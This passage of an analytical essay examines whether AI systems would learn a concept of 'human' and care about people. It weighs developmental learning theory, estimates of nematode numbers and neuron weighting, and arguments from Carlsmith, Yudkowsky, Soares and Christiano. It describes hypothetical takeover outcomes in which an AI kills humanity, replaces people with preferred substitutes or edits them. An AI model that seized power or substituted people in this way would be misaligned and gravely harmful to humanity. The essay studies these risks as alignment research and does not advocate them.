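Optimists can also give up the premise about infants and point out that the hypothesis was only ever about capable learners. The theorem about natural latents assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about what they observe. A newborn and its mother don't, so the theorem doesn't imply that they share any concepts. This reply is fair, but if newborns' failures don't count against the hypothesis, their interest in faces can't count much in its favour.

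The optimists can go further and argue that a category which starts broad and later narrows is just what they would expect. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied simple networks that learn which properties go with which things, such as that a canary can fly. They broke the training data down into separate distinctions, such as animal/plant and bird/fish. Each distinction has a strength s, which is larger the more of the data it explains. A network that starts out knowing almost nothing learns a distinction in a time of roughly

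t = (τ / s) · ln(s / ε)

where τ depends on the speed of learning and ε is a small number that reflects how little the network knows at the start. If ε is 0.01, the network learns a distinction of strength 3 after 1.9τ and one of strength 1 after 4.6τ. In data that form a hierarchy, broader distinctions are stronger, so the network learns them first. The proof covers networks with two layers of connections and no nonlinear steps, but simulations of a more complex network had shown the same order. With only one layer, a network learns all the distinctions at about the same time.

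A learner acquiring the concept "human" would therefore separate animate from inanimate things first, as infants do. Language models seem to learn in a similar order. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that they learn broader categories of meaning faster than narrower ones. *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) found that GPT-2 small, an early language model, behaved in ways typical of a whole class of words before it learned how individual words are used. However, *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) argues that a learner which stores only individual examples can produce the same pattern, so the order alone doesn't show that a learner has formed an abstraction.

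The theory also gives no reason for a network to stop dividing at "human". A network keeps dividing its categories as long as the differences are strong enough to learn. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli calculated how coherent a category must be for a network to learn it, and the threshold is low. In a world of 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, a network can easily learn a category of 40 objects that tend to share 40 features. "Human" would surely meet the threshold, but so might "child" or "people who look like my family", and infants do come to prefer faces from their own ethnic group. To show that "human" is a natural boundary, researchers would need to find that it is much stronger than the divisions just above and below it.

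Learning in this order also causes temporary mistakes. Partway through training, the network's estimate that a salmon can fly rises and then falls, because the network has learned about animals in general but not yet how birds differ from fish. Children make similar errors, such as believing that worms have bones. If a learner acquired care at this stage, it might spread to everything animate. It would then matter a good deal whether the concept or the care came first.

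### Concepts that arrive before motives

In today's AI systems, the concept probably comes first. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superhuman AI. AI systems begin by learning from a vast amount of human writing, so they need concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. Carlsmith thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape the systems' motivations.

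Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives. But it couldn't make people want fitness as such, because nobody had the concept until recently, so it relied on substitutes such as hunger and affection for babies.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) provides some evidence of how early concepts form. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues studied two small language models at 19 points during training. They located the part of a model's internal activity that carried a concept, such as the general class a noun belongs to. They measured how sensitive the model's prediction errors were to that part, and subtracted the result for a control task with random labels. For classes of noun and types of name, this sensitivity mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 of 143,000,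 within the first 1% of training.

Wang and colleagues warn that their measure isn't evidence that a model uses a concept, and they didn't test the boundary between humans and animals separately. *ExpertLens* (2025), another study of a model's development, found that the model's hierarchy of concepts, in which "dog" and "cat" belong under "animal", also seemed to settle partway through training.

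Infants are attracted to faces before they have much of a concept of anything. Developers usually train a model to treat people well only after training it on a lot of text about them, so the infants' broad early category is less of a warning about AI than it would be if AIs learned in the same order.

Carlsmith accepts that an AI could understand human concepts without being motivated by them, and he thinks it quite plausible that current systems have strange motives. The argument is also hard to apply to "human" in particular, because a model trained on text will learn "animal", "person" and "fictional character" early too. If broad concepts come first, it will have learned "animate" even earlier. Early learning may make it more likely that care attaches to some concept that includes people, but it doesn't favour "human" over the others.

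### Several natural categories at once

A pessimist can therefore accept that "human" is a natural abstraction and still reject the conclusion. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two natural latents explain the same observations, they contain the same information. But a different set of observations may have a different natural latent. A hand and a face behind a hedge point to "human", but two glimpses of a dark shape crossing a field may have only "animate" in common. A capable learner would benefit from both concepts, and probably from "agent" and "person" as well.

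Something in training has to pick out the right concept. If every example of good treatment involves an adult who is awake and talking, all four concepts fit the examples equally well. A developer could add examples with sleeping people, dogs and dolls, but would have to think in advance of the cases that matter.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes what might happen if an AI's care were slightly wrong. They suppose that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count all life forms almost equally as "people" and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous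 animals on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, because they don't expect an AI to get even this close to caring about people.

They list seven such outcomes, and only the paradise for nematodes clearly comes from drawing the category too widely. Another, in which the AI turns everyone into a digital copy, raises the question of whether a copy is still the same person. In the other five, the AI could know exactly who is human and still be wrong about what is good for them. A perfect concept of "human" would therefore remove only a small part of the danger. Likewise, evidence that infants' category is too broad supports only a small part of the pessimists' case.

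Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that one preference can distort another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to edit them, even if it started with an accurate concept of a human.

Carlsmith agrees that if an AI were to optimise the whole future as hard as it could, its values would have to be exactly right. He thinks developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Its motives could be imperfect, just as a cat-recognition program can be reliable enough to use even though a specially altered picture would fool it. He still calls it extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives in AIs smarter than people.

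For an AI of this kind, a broad category could even be useful. An AI that refuses to kill anything animate will refuse to kill people, including those who are asleep or whose faces it can't see. It would also refuse to give a child medicine for intestinal worms, so the rule would need exceptions. But protecting other animals too wouldn't by itself put anyone at risk. The danger is greater when an AI uses the category to divide up resources or to decide which beings should exist.

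### Dilution: humans among the nematodes

Dilution occurs when an AI's concern includes humans along with so many other beings that little is left for each. Nematodes are the extreme case. *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, 2019) estimates from 6,759 soil samples that 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes live in the world's surface soils. *World Population Day* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) projects a population of 8.2 billion people for July 2026, which makes about 54 billion nematodes for every person. If an AI cared only about humans and these nematodes, and counted each individual equally, humanity would get one part in 54 billion of its care.

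Even this tiny share might keep people alive. In a reply to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. Humanity's equal share is about 19 times the lower figure but about a fiftieth of the higher one. That share assumes the AI spends all its resources on care. If it spent only a millionth of them, humanity's share would fall far below a trillionth of the total.

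Few people would count a worm equally with a person, so a fairer test gives more weight to more complex minds. Vasco Grilo (2025) does this in an analysis of the *total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*. An animal with n neurons gets the weight

w = (n / 86 billion)^k

where 86 billion is the number of neurons in a human brain, and k determines how much neurons matter. A nematode in this analysis has 240 neurons. The table combines Grilo's formula with the population figures above.

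| k | Total weight of nematodes for each unit of human weight | Humanity's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all animals equal) | 54 billion | 1 in 54 billion |
| 0.5 | 2.8 million | 1 in 2.8 million |
| 1 (all neurons equal) | 150 | 0.7% |
| 1.25 | 1.1 | 48% |
| 1.5 | 0.008 | 99% |

The result depends almost entirely on k. Grilo prefers 0.5, which would leave humanity with far more than a billionth if the AI spent everything on care. Counting other animals makes the dilution worse. In Grilo's figures, nonhuman animals together have about 268 times as many neurons as humanity, mostly in nematodes, other small soil animals and wild fish.

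Nobody knows the right value of k, or whether neurons are the right thing to count. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has tried to compare welfare across species, found no straightforward evidence that differences in neuron counts reliably predict the capacities that matter for welfare. Bees have few neurons but can play and recognise an object with one sense when they know it through another. Rethink Priorities recommends using neuron counts only alongside other measures.

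Weighting concern by intelligence would keep worms from outweighing humanity by their numbers, but it could also reduce concern for young children and people with dementia. Most people would reject that. A boundary around the species avoids this problem, which is one reason to want an AI to have the concept "human" as well as some measure of minds.

### Substitution: better than the real thing

The shares in the table are based on the assumption that the AI looks after the animals that already exist. A powerful AI might be able to choose which beings to create. It could then practice substitution, replacing humans with something that satisfied its concern and required fewer resources.

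Grilo's formula shows how easily this could happen. Suppose that running a brain takes about the same resources per neuron whatever its size, which seems to be roughly true among mammals. An AI that wanted the most weight for its resources would then compare brains by weight per neuron, which is proportional to n^(k−1), and no value of k makes a human brain the best choice. If k is 0.5, smaller brains are better, and one person's neurons would count about 19,000 times as much if the AI divided them among nematodes. If k is 1.5, bigger brains are better, and a mind with 100 times as many neurons as a human would provide ten times as much weight per neuron. If k is exactly 1, size makes no difference.

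An AI that cared about humanlike things could make a similar swap. Suppose it scored a real person at 0.90 for "humanness" and an artificial companion at 0.95, and that both took the same resources to maintain. If it divided its resources in proportion to the scores, the person would get nearly half. If it tried to get the highest total score, it would put everything into companions, even if the difference in scores were much smaller.

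Newborns show this weakness on a small scale when they prefer a top-heavy scrambled face to a real one. Three-month-olds no longer do, so a richer concept can correct some of these mistakes. But it may not remove the problem. In the networks that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli studied, category membership falls on a scale, with the most typical members at the far end. An AI that wanted the most typical humans possible might have little interest in real people.

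In the same discussion with Christiano, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". He expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of humans, which he didn't count as survival. In the post itself, he compared people to horses, some of which are still around because humans like them. Humans would survive for the same reason only if the AI liked having them around more than anything else it could make from the same materials.

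Substitution is therefore a greater danger than dilution. Dilution leaves people some share, which may be enough to live on, but substitution can leave them nothing even when the AI's concept is almost right.

### Caring about what weaker agents want

Some people who think AIs might turn out slightly nice have suggested that an AI could instead care, at least a little, about existing agents weaker than itself getting what they actually want. It wouldn't need a concept that covers only *Homo sapiens*. A broad concept of an agent would be an advantage, because it would include people whatever else it included.

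The word "existing" would help to prevent substitution, because an AI that cared about the people already alive couldn't satisfy that care by making better ones. Attention to their actual wishes would also help, because the AI would have a reason to try something else if people objected to its plan for helping them. Such care might also take few resources. In his reply to Soares, Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would gladly spend more than that on goals such as preserving the environment and treating fictional characters well. He sees many plausible ways for an AI to care a little about the civilisation that created it. Even so, he thought an AI takeover would have roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

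Christiano's phrase also suggests a way to aim care without using a category. "The civilisation that created me" refers to one particular group, much as an imprinted gosling follows one particular goose, and nothing else fits the description better. But an AI would still have to decide who belongs to that civilisation, including whether its members' descendants or digital copies count.

"Agent" and "preference" are no easier to define. Infants treat animated shapes as agents, and a nematode searching for food might count as one too, so dilution would remain. People also want things that conflict, or that they would regret getting, which is how several of the outcomes on Yudkowsky and Soares's list come about. Newborns and patients in a coma can't say what they want, so an AI that cared only about the wishes it could detect might overlook them, even if it knew they were human.
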